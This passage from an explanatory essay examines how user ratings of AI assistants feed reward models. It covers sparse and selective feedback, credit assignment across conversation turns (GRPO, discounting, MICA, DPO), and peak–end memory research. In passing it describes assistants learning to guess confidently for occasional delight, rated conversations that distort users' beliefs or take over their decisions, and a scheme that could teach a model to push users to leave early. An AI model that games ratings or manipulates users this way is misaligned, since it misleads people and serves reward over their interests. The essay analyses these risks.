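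*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports similarly sparse ratings for Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. People rate far more often when a study asks them to, as in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026).

| Setting | Reaction | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | heart | about 0.1% of messages |
| Cider Chat | thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
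| Asta | thumbs-up or thumbs-down | under 2% of reports |
| Asta, one tool | clicking a link in the report | at least 15% of reports |
| Genomics study | requested feedback | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

If developers count every rating equally, a user's influence is their number of turns multiplied by the share they rate. For example, an enthusiast who has 1,000 turns a month and rates 2 per cent of them contributes 20 ratings, while a hundred casual users who each have 20 turns and rate 0.5 per cent contribute 10 in total. The reward model will then mostly reflect what the enthusiast likes and the kinds of task the enthusiast brings.

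People also choose which experiences to rate. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu and colleagues, 2022) explains that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave online reviews than people with moderate ones. According to research summarised in *Less Can Be More* (2023), product ratings often form a J shape, with many positive ratings and a few extremely negative ones. Follow-up messages to AI assistants are more often negative than positive. In Cider Chat, about 7 per cent of turns contained negative sentiment and 1 per cent positive. Conversations with negative sentiment were also longer, at about ten turns compared with six for positive ones, so each supplies more training examples if developers count by turn.

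The mix of rated conversations can change over time even if users' preferences don't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They found that conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's personal decisions made up a larger share in late 2025 than in late 2024. One possible explanation they give is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send fewer complaints about those mistakes and other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

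The conversations that caused concern also had a higher-than-average *positivity rate*, which is the number of thumbs-up ratings divided by the total number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a reason to worry about training on such ratings, although the comparison covers only people who chose to rate.

Developers can partly correct for differences in how often people rate. They can give every user the same total weight, or give more weight to ratings from users who were less likely to submit one. If one group rates 1 conversation in 200 and another rates 1 in 50, each rating from the first group should count four times as much as one from the second. *USM* (2024) describes a recommendation system that weights survey responses this way, using a separate model to estimate how likely each user is to respond. The method can't help with people who never rate anything, and it is unreliable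 when people's opinions affect whether they rate.

### Why a click can reward peaks

Even if every user rated honestly and reacted equally often, thumbs would still lose information, because a thumb has no scale. Suppose users could score their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and press thumbs-up whenever it reaches 8. One assistant always gives answers worth 6. Another gives an answer worth 9 a fifth of the time and an answer worth 5 otherwise, for a mean of

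0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8.

The steady assistant is better on average and never gets a thumbs-up, while the erratic one gets a thumbs-up for 20 per cent of its answers. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the reason is general. The rate of thumbs-ups measures how often satisfaction reaches the threshold t,

P(thumbs-up) = P(satisfaction ≥ t),

and it is unaffected by how far above or below t an answer falls. Improving an answer from 5 to 7 earns nothing, and neither does preventing it from falling to 2.

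A user might, for example, ask for the title of a half-remembered novel. The assistant can make a confident guess that is right one time in five, or explain how to narrow the search. The guess delights one user in five and the explanation is mildly useful to everyone, so training on thumbs-ups favours guessing. This can happen even if every user remembers and judges each conversation perfectly, because the preference for occasional delight comes from counting clicks across conversations.

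Real users have different thresholds for being satisfied with a reply. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 1-to-5 ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies. They counted 4 and above as satisfied, and modelled separately for each person what raises a reply from 3 to 4. A simple method that reused a person's past scores correlated with the new ratings at 0.33. The best general-purpose AI judge, which was given the reply but not the person's history, reached only 0.21. Ratings therefore seem to depend a great deal on who gives them, and a pooled reward model usually lacks that information.

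These differences can weaken the threshold effect. If users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 10, an answer worth 6 would please 60 per cent of them and an answer worth 9 would please 90 per cent. The steady assistant would then get thumbs-ups for 60 per cent of its answers and the erratic one for 58 per cent, in line with the average worth of their answers. Gölz and colleagues cite a similar result for elections, in which vote counts recover total utility if each person's chance of voting for an option equals its utility to that person. The erratic assistant gains its advantage when most thresholds are high. The low reaction rates are consistent with high thresholds, but they would be just as low if pleased users didn't bother to click.

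Thumbs-down ratings can offset the effect, depending on when people use them. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0.

| Measure | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction | 6 | 5.8 |
| Thumbs-up at 8 or above | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same, with thumbs-down at 5 or below | 0 | −0.6 |
| The same, with thumbs-down at 3 or below | 0 | 0.2 |

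If users press thumbs-down on answers worth 5 or less, the erratic assistant loses far more than it gains. The steady assistant would still score higher if the developer cut the penalty for a thumbs-down to just over a quarter of a point. But if users only press thumbs-down on answers worth 3 or less, answers worth 5 receive no penalty and the thumbs-down button changes nothing. The right penalty also depends on how readily people use each button, and the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies even within Meta's data.

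## How is one rating of a whole conversation shared among its turns?

A star rating at the end of a conversation covers everything the assistant wrote, so developers who want to train on it need a rule for dividing it among the turns. In conversations A and B from the earlier example, the five turns had qualities of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3, 3, 9, 3, 8. If users rate by averaging the peak and final turns, the log contains only a 6 for A and an 8.5 for B.

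### Adding up the steps

One rule is to treat the rating as a sum. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it for simulated robots and Atari games, years before companies applied RLHF to chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. They judged whole clips, but the training algorithm needed a reward for every step within a clip. The researchers therefore assumed that

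P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ r(oₜ¹, aₜ¹) − Σ r(oₜ², aₜ²) ),

where oₜ is what the system observed at step t, aₜ is what it did, and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that a clip's score is now the sum of the rewards for its steps. It is also the sum-of-rewards assumption in its original form. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that weighting every step equally could be read as modelling a person who doesn't care when things happen, and that it would also be reasonable to infer from the data how people weight time.

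Assuming that a conversation's rating is the sum of its turns' values lets developers learn about single turns from ratings of whole conversations. Suppose two conversations are identical except that the assistant asks a clarifying question in one and guesses in the other, and users rate the first 2 points higher. Under this assumption, the question is worth 2 points more than the guess. Real conversations differ in many ways at once, but a statistical fit can separate the contributions if the same kinds of reply occur in many different combinations. For most of their standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. But that feedback was on clips of one or two seconds, in which the peak and the ending can't differ from the average as much as they can in a long conversation.

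An invented example shows what happens if people don't judge by sums. Suppose each reply in a five-turn conversation is equally likely to have a quality of 3, 6 or 9, independently of the others, and users rate the conversation by the average of its peak and end. The developer then fits rewards for the replies so that their sum matches these ratings as closely as possible. The table shows how much the fitted rewards increase when one reply improves.

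| Improvement to one reply | Effect on the mean quality | Fitted reward, position ignored | Fitted reward, turns 1 to 4 | Fitted reward, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| From 6 to 9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.80 |

If the reward model can't detect where a reply comes in the conversation, it still learns to score better replies higher, but it gives only about half the reward it should for improving a weak reply to a decent one. If it can detect the last turn, it gives almost no reward for that improvement on any other turn. Reward models for chat receive the conversation so far, so a message such as "Thanks, that's all" makes the last turn easy to detect.

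Researchers have also proposed replacing the sum with regret, which is how far each decision fell short of the best available one, or with weights over time that the model learns from data.

### From totals to star ratings

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to ratings of single episodes on a scale such as "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". Their reward model predicts a reward for each step and adds these up to a total, called the *return*. The method then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, and divides this range into one interval for each rating. The probability that a person gives rating i is proportional to

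exp[ −k · (R − Bᵢ) · (R − Bᵢ₊₁) ],

where R is the rescaled return, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the ends of the interval for rating i, and a higher k means that ratings follow the return more closely. The product of the two brackets is negative only if R lies inside the interval, so the rating whose interval contains R is the most probable. For example, with four equal intervals, k = 20 and R = 0.6, the probabilities are 1 per cent for "very bad", 23 for "bad", 62 for "good" and 14 for "very good". Training changes the rewards of the steps until such predictions fit the ratings that people gave.

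In practice the intervals differ in width. White and colleagues set the boundaries so that the number of episodes in each interval matches the number that people gave the corresponding rating. If a rater calls nearly everything "very good", the top interval becomes wider.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale has two levels, and a star scale usually has five. More levels did not always work better in tests with simulated raters. On one walking task, the method beat pairwise comparisons when it used five or six levels. On a task with a four-legged robot, it beat them with two or three levels, and adding more made it perform worse.

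Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that White and colleagues' formula pulls all episodes with the same rating towards the middle of the interval, although two "good" episodes can differ in quality. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It picks one episode from each rating class, ranks these episodes by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If episodes rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, because ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next and so give the training algorithm no direction in which to improve.

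Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards a person has in mind are always among the solutions that minimise R4's loss. The older formula doesn't guarantee this. But the proof assumes that people rate without error and that a higher rating always means a higher discounted sum of rewards, so it doesn't cover people who rate a conversation by its most intense moment and its ending.

The paper also includes a study with eight people, who rated short recordings of simulated robots. Seven rated a robot arm and six rated a hopping robot, with 100 ratings per task. The number of rating classes they chose to use ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings and trained a robot controller with each model. On both tasks, controllers learned faster and reached higher scores with R4 than with the older method (p < 0.006). The participants found rating easy,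 reporting an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Raters also often gave different ratings to recordings with similar scores on the task's own measure. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that people have preferences the measure doesn't capture. Raters who gave extra weight to a recording's peak or ending would produce the same pattern, but the study did not test for this.

### The same score for every turn

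When developers train language models, they often don't estimate rewards for individual steps at all. They give every turn the score of the whole conversation, which is known as *broadcasting*. A common algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / s,

where Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes what the model wrote in attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

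*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses this method to train a model that can ask clarifying questions. It samples four conversations per task and applies each conversation's advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) the model produced in it, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get the same advantage. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assigns the final reward to all intermediate responses. Its formula averages first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so a long response counts no more than a short one. A response in a 50-step attempt gets a tenth the weight of one in a five-step attempt.

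If A and B are the two conversations in a group, with ratings of 6 and 8.5, the mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 1.25. The advantages are

A: (6 − 7.25) / 1.25 = −1
B: (8.5 − 7.25) / 1.25 = +1

and every turn gets the advantage of its conversation.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage in A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Quality in B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
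| Advantage in B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Training therefore makes five decent replies less likely and three weak ones more likely. If users had rated each conversation by the mean of its replies, giving A 6 and B 5.2, all ten signs would be reversed. The size of the gap doesn't matter in a group of two, so ratings of 8.4 and 8.5 would also give −1 and +1.

A single group can therefore push the model in the wrong direction on most of its replies, but training uses many groups. If a kind of reply has no effect on ratings, it will appear about as often in highly rated conversations as in poorly rated ones, and the pushes will roughly cancel. The combined signal therefore reflects the average effect of each kind of reply on the rating. Broadcasting adds a lot of noise, but it doesn't favour any part of the conversation.

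This method passes on any bias in the ratings. In the invented example with qualities of 3, 6 and 9, improving a reply in one of the first four turns from 3 to 6 raises a peak–end rating by 0.02 points on average, while the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If users rated by the mean quality of the turns, the same improvement would raise the rating by 0.6 points, against a standard deviation of 1.1. With peak–end ratings, the incentive to improve the middle of a conversation is so small that it would be very hard to detect among the noise.

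Groups in which every conversation gets the same score have no effect on training, because all the advantages are zero. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service models on tasks that end in success or failure. Over the whole training run, about 39 per cent of the smaller model's groups and 31 per cent of the larger model's were all successes or all failures.

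GRPO is also hard to use with real users, because it needs several conversations from the same starting point and a user normally has only one. The scores within a group therefore have to come from a reward model, a simulated user or an automatic check.

### When the algorithm favours the end

Developers can attach the score to the last turn instead of copying it to every turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises a single score for the whole attempt as noisy and arbitrary, and assigns the reward for a correct answer only to the final turn. The credit earlier turns receive then depends on how the algorithm passes the reward back.

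Reinforcement learning usually shrinks a reward by a *discount factor* γ for every step between an action and the reward. If a conversation has T turns and a single reward R arrives at the end, then

credit for turn t = γ^(T−t) · R.

With γ = 0.9, the turns of a five-turn conversation receive 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1 times the reward, in order. The first turn receives 0.14 times the reward in a 20-turn conversation and 0.006 times in a 50-turn one. Training then affects the last reply most, even if the user weighted all turns equally. With γ = 1, every turn receives the full reward, as in broadcasting.

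Discounting has the opposite effect when every turn has its own reward. White and colleagues' method computes returns by multiplying the reward of step t by γ^(t−1), so with γ = 0.9 the first turn has a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 0.66. If the rewards equal the qualities, A's total falls from 30 to 24.6 and B's from 26 to 20.4. B loses proportionally more because its best replies come late.

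Another source of uneven credit among turns is the *critic*, a second network that many algorithms train to predict the reward still to come. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used for RLHF, credits an action according to how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) explains that PPO measures this by combining estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step.

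If the critic is still untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, an action n steps before the end receives (γλ)ⁿ of the final reward. In RLHF, a step is usually one token. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the share falls below 1 per cent 90 tokens before the end, so early in training nearly all the credit would go to the last few sentences of the conversation. A good critic prevents this. If a reply in the third turn makes a high rating likely, the critic's prediction rises at that point, and the reply gets the credit straight away.

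### Trace-Mediated Peak Bias

*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) claims that a learning algorithm can overvalue peaks in reward even if it receives the correct reward at every step. The paper uses a task with two doors, each leading to a path of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the other steps. The steady path is better, with a total reward of 20 against 16, or 16.05 against 12.81 with a discount factor of 0.95.

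A small neural network with 16 hidden units learned to predict these values over 1,000 episodes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a network's weights, the network wrongly rated the path with the peak above the steady one when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50. The error disappeared with RMSprop, which adapts the size of each adjustment.

Veselý and colleagues attribute the error to *eligibility traces*. A trace is a fading record of the states the system recently passed through. When a reward differs from what was predicted, the algorithm uses the trace to adjust its predictions for all of those states. Under SGD, the adjustment is proportional to that difference, so a reward of 10 changes the network abruptly. Since the network uses the same weights for every state, this also shifts its other predictions. RMSprop divides each adjustment by the recent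 typical size of the gradients, which makes the change less abrupt.

The experiment is better evidence about peaks than about endings. Its loss function weights the prediction error at step t by λᵗ. With λ = 0.3, the tenth step has a weight of about 0.00002, so the final reward of 6 can hardly have influenced the result.

The position of the peak may also explain part of the effect. After discounting, the first three rewards add up to 5.7 on the steady path and 9.0 on the path with the peak. The totals are about equal after five steps, and the steady path is ahead from the sixth step onward. A network that had effectively learned only the first three or four steps would prefer the path with the peak, even without any shocks. A loss that gives later steps so little weight might produce such a network. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help distinguish the two explanations.

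Veselý and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods such as RMSprop are necessary for rational value estimates, and that people's peak–end judgements might arise because the brain lacks an equivalent. These are broad conclusions to draw from one small network and one task. Elelimy and White also found that adaptive methods can cause errors. If developers simply add Adam, the most popular of these methods, to an algorithm that updates its traces step by step, the algorithm no longer gives the result that traces are meant to reproduce. Veselý and colleagues avoided this problem by using a forward-looking loss instead of a running trace, but the problem still weakens their general recommendation of adaptive methods.

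The setting also differs greatly from RLHF. The network received a reward at every step, while a user gives one rating for a whole conversation. The network learned to predict values, but its predictions didn't change any policy. This mechanism cannot arise in GRPO, which has no critic. PPO has one, but developers typically set λ close to 1, outside the range where the error appeared, and train with Adam or a similar optimizer. The paper therefore provides little reason to think that RLHF algorithms exaggerate peaks by themselves.

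### Scoring the turns separately

Developers don't have to divide up a rating if they have some information about each turn. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for this case. It calculates the group's mean and standard deviation from the average score of each conversation, then uses them to normalize the score of each turn. If someone could score the turns of A and B by their true quality, the conversations would average 6 and 5.2, giving a group mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Every turn of A would get an advantage of +1. The turns of B would get −6.5, −6.5, +8.5, −6.5 and +6, which average −1. Training would then discourage B's three weak replies and encourage its two good ones.

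Turns also affect each other, so a reply may deserve credit for what happens later. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) presents a formula that gives each turn the advantage of the final outcome plus its own advantage and those of all later turns. A question in the first turn can therefore get credit for a good answer in the fourth, even if the question didn't contribute to that answer.

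The cleanest way to find out whether a turn contributed is to rerun the conversation from that point. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes this method for a voice assistant that carries out tasks with software tools. When a conversation reaches an important intermediate state, the training system saves the dialogue and the database, then samples several continuations from that point. The continuations share the same past, so differences in their outcomes can't be due to earlier turns. This works because the environment is a computer program, which can be reset to an earlier state, unlike a real user.

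Zhao and colleagues instead use the user's next message. Their customer-service model talks to a simulated user, and the final state of a database shows whether it solved the problem. Along with each message, the simulator also produces a hidden label for what the user is doing. Confirming something, providing information that the model asked for or closing the conversation counts as +1, a vague message as 0, and asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind as −1. The method compares these values across attempts at the same point in the conversation and adds the result to the broadcast outcome:

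advantage of a turn = advantage of the outcome + 0.5 · advantage of the reaction.

In tests across nine customer-service domains, the success rate for a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 34.7 per cent with training on outcomes alone to 40.6 per cent, and for one with 14 billion it rose from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from telecoms support. In one telecoms test, the larger model went from 26 to 84 per cent, but it did slightly worse in two of the three retail tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because telecoms users carry out steps on their own phones and then report what happened, so their next message shows whether the last instruction worked. In a retail task, the user may never see the model's mistake.

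The timing of the reactions mattered too. In a single run with the smaller model, the method reached 39.4 per cent. Assigning each reaction to the wrong neighbouring turn lowered this to 33.9 per cent, and using random reactions lowered it to 32.7 per cent. Both results were below the 34.7 per cent from outcomes alone.

The weight of 0.5 makes the reaction count less than the outcome, so training often still reinforces weak replies in successful conversations. If the outcome advantage is +1 and the reaction advantage is −1, the turn's total is +0.5. The total becomes negative only if the bad reaction was unusual. With the same outcome advantage, if only one of eight attempts drew a complaint, that attempt's reaction advantage would be about −2.6 and its total about −0.3.

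The hidden labels are the main obstacle to using the method outside a simulation. Real users don't label their messages, and language models make many mistakes when labelling them, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the labels are also a questionable basis for assigning credit. A user changing their mind counts against the previous reply, even if the reply didn't cause the change. Closing the conversation counts in the reply's favour, so without the check on the database, a model might learn to encourage users to leave early.

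*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with conversations that have no such check. Its model gives emotional support to a simulated user, and the system represents the user's unmet needs for empathy as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means that all needs are met. An AI judge updates the point after every reply, and the reward for the reply is how much closer the point moved to the origin. If the distance starts at 10 and is 8, 8, 3 and 2 after each of four replies, the replies earn 2, 0, 5 and 1.

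MICA combines two comparisons with equal weight. The first compares a reply's own reward with the rewards of all turns in the group. The second adds later rewards to the reply's own, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn, and compares the total with those of other conversations at the same turn. The second reply in the example has a reward of zero, but its total is 0.95 × 5 + 0.9025 × 1, or about 5.7. It therefore gets some credit in case it contributed to the third reply's reward.

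The table shows average scores on EMPA, a test of empathy in long conversations. The GRPO models received the same rewards, but summed into one score per conversation, so the comparison shows fairly directly how much dividing credit among turns helps.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
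| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

The gains are large, but the training environment is adapted from EMPA, so the models practised on something very similar to the test. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the largest model scored 75.7 with MICA and 74.6 with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained with three different AI judges, and the EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge, although all three could make the same mistakes in scoring what comforts people. Zhang and colleagues name the need for feedback on every turn as a key limitation, since it is hard to obtain in the real world.

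Without discounting, MICA's rewards always add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, which is 8 in the example. Two conversations with the same start and the same final state therefore get the same total, however bad the middle of one of them was. That may be acceptable if the aim is for the user to feel better afterwards, but it means that scoring every turn doesn't necessarily reward average quality.

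DPO, which trains directly on pairs, runs into the same choice. Developers can apply it to whole conversations. The log-probability of everything the assistant wrote is the sum of the log-probabilities of its replies, so DPO's reward for a conversation is a sum over turns as well:

r̂(conversation) = Σ β · log[ π(yₜ | xₜ) / π₀(yₜ | xₜ) ],

where xₜ is the conversation up to turn t and yₜ is the reply. If a user prefers B to A, the loss raises this sum for B and lowers it for A, with equal weight on every turn, so B's weak replies benefit once more.

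Alternatively, developers can compare two replies at the same point in a conversation, as in Jin and colleagues' method of rewriting replies after a complaint. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of credit assignment myopic because it shows which reply looks better at that step but can't trace a later failure back to an earlier decision. Their survey covers systems that search the web over many steps, and they base the criticism on how the method works, not on an experiment. The criticism seems to apply to conversations too, because a clarifying question can look worse than an immediate answer until the user replies.

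Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, study how to split the score of a single response among its sentences and words. They argue that very fine splitting can amplify noise and make training unstable when people's preferences are noisy and refer only to the whole response. Their method estimates each sentence's share by replacing the sentence with variants and measuring how the reward model's score changes. Developers could try the same with the turns of a conversation, but the shares would still add up to the original score. If a user gave B an 8.5 because of its peak and its ending, a reward model that had learned to predict such ratings would assign most of the credit to those two turns and very little blame to the three weak ones.

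## Do people judge an experience by its peak and its end?

The ratings of 6 for conversation A and 8.5 for conversation B rest on an assumption about how people judge experiences afterwards. The evidence for it comes from psychology, mostly from experiments with short films, cold water and medical procedures.

Psychologists distinguish how good or bad someone feels at each moment (*momentary utility*) from how good or bad that person later judges the whole episode to have been (*remembered utility*). They usually measure the first with repeated ratings during the episode and the second with a single rating afterwards. They then look for a rule that predicts the later rating from the earlier ones. If the momentary ratings are u₁ to u_T, three simple rules are

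sum = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T
mean = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) / T
peak–end average = (u_peak + u_T) / 2,

where u_peak is the most intense rating.

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) explains why the sum seems the logical choice. If someone has nine painful injections instead of seven, the extra suffering is the pain of the eighth and ninth. The sum also satisfies *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding a painful moment makes an episode worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better. The other two rules can violate this principle.

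In an experiment that Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, participants read several series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given by another person every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it added five more minutes of discomfort.

| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 |
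| Peak–end average | 8 | 6 |

The sum predicts the wrong order. The mean and the peak–end average both predict the right one, but the mean hardly changes. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes the difference in people's judgements as large. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the judgements, and duration added 3 per cent. However, the participants were judging a stranger's experience from a few numbers rather than something they had felt themselves.

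Under the peak–end rule, people judging an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment, extra weight to its last moment, and almost no weight to how long it lasted (*duration neglect*). Each of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, someone who averaged every moment would neglect duration without giving extra weight to the peak or the end.

### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students short, plotless films. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and others were very unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version about half a minute long and another about three times as long. Each student saw some films in the short version and others in the long one. While watching, students moved a slider between −7 and 7 to show how they felt. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre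 line.

Tripling a film's length had little effect on its score. The pleasant films averaged 50 in the short version and 53 in the long one, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of them, one of a puppy playing with a flower and one of waves breaking on a beach, scored lower in the long version, even though the students' feelings stayed positive throughout the wave film and until almost the end of the puppy film.

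The students rated the long versions of the unpleasant films as more uncomfortable than the short versions, at 65 against 55. But they also felt worse the longer they watched. After the researchers controlled for the peak and the end, the correlation between duration and overall discomfort fell from 0.25 to −0.02.

The evidence about peaks and endings is less clear. These are average correlations with the overall rating, calculated separately for each student:

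| Predictor | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak, controlling for the end | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| End, controlling for the peak | 0.25 | 0.04 |

For the unpleasant films, the ending added essentially nothing to the prediction once the peak was known. But those films felt steadily worse, so the worst moment usually came near the end, and the peak and end measures correlated at 0.91. With so much overlap, the data can't show which one mattered.

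The study is even less able to distinguish the peak–end average from the mean. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the mean, found that it "offered no new information", and preferred the peak and the end because those measures required only two moments. They had deliberately chosen films during which people's feelings changed little, so all three measures were bound to be similar.

In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the films after seeing all of them, and half knew in advance that they would do so. For the unpleasant films, duration correlated with the rankings at 0.24 among students who knew and 0.12 among those who didn't and had to rely on memory, though the difference was only marginally significant. None of these students gave ratings while watching, yet their average rankings of the unpleasant films correlated at 0.86 with the ratings from the first experiment. Schäfer,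 Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, regard this agreement as an important justification for asking people how they feel during an experience, because it suggests that doing so doesn't distort what they say about it later.

### Cold water

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would choose additional pain if it came with a better ending. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of these two trials. The students expected three trials from the start, and after the first two they chose which one to repeat.

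Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial, which nobody who wanted to minimise pain would have done. The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who had noticed little or no improvement, 6 chose the shorter trial. In a repeat of the experiment without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, but the combined result of the two experiments, 46 out of 69, is clearer.

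Losing track of time does not fully explain the students' choices. Seventeen of the 32 correctly identified the longer trial, nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall and at only 0.16 with which they thought was longer. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people often know how long an experience lasted but don't use that knowledge when they judge it. They call the choice a mistake because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water.

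This experiment is good evidence that people don't judge an experience by adding up its discomfort, but it doesn't necessarily rule out that they average it. Discomfort was about 8.3 after the first minute and fell by 2.65 during the additional 30 seconds of warming. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7 over those 30 seconds. If the first minute averaged more than 7, the longer trial had a lower mean as well as a better ending, so someone who judged by the mean would also have chosen it.

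### Colonoscopies

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in medicine. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that 101 patients rated their discomfort every minute during colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Ratings of discomfort at the worst moment and in the last few minutes were together a good predictor of how patients judged the procedure, both straight afterwards and a month later, while duration was not. When the study was published in 1996, it covered 154 colonoscopies and 133 lithotripsies, in which doctors break up kidney stones with shock waves.

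Patients with a mild ending may have had an easier procedure in other ways, so this kind of study can't show that the ending itself changed their memories. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that tested whether it did. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Staff learned which patients would get this longer ending only in the final stage of the procedure, so they couldn't treat them differently before then.

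The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 10. The peak–end average is calculated from the figures for peak and final pain.

| Measure | Standard procedure | Longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Mean pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Peak–end average | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Remembered discomfort fell by half a point, which is close to the fall in the peak–end average and more than twice the fall in the mean. But given the margin of error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the data are still compatible with patients judging purely by the mean. Patients with the longer ending were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years (53 against 48 per cent). That difference could be chance, as it became statistically significant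 only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

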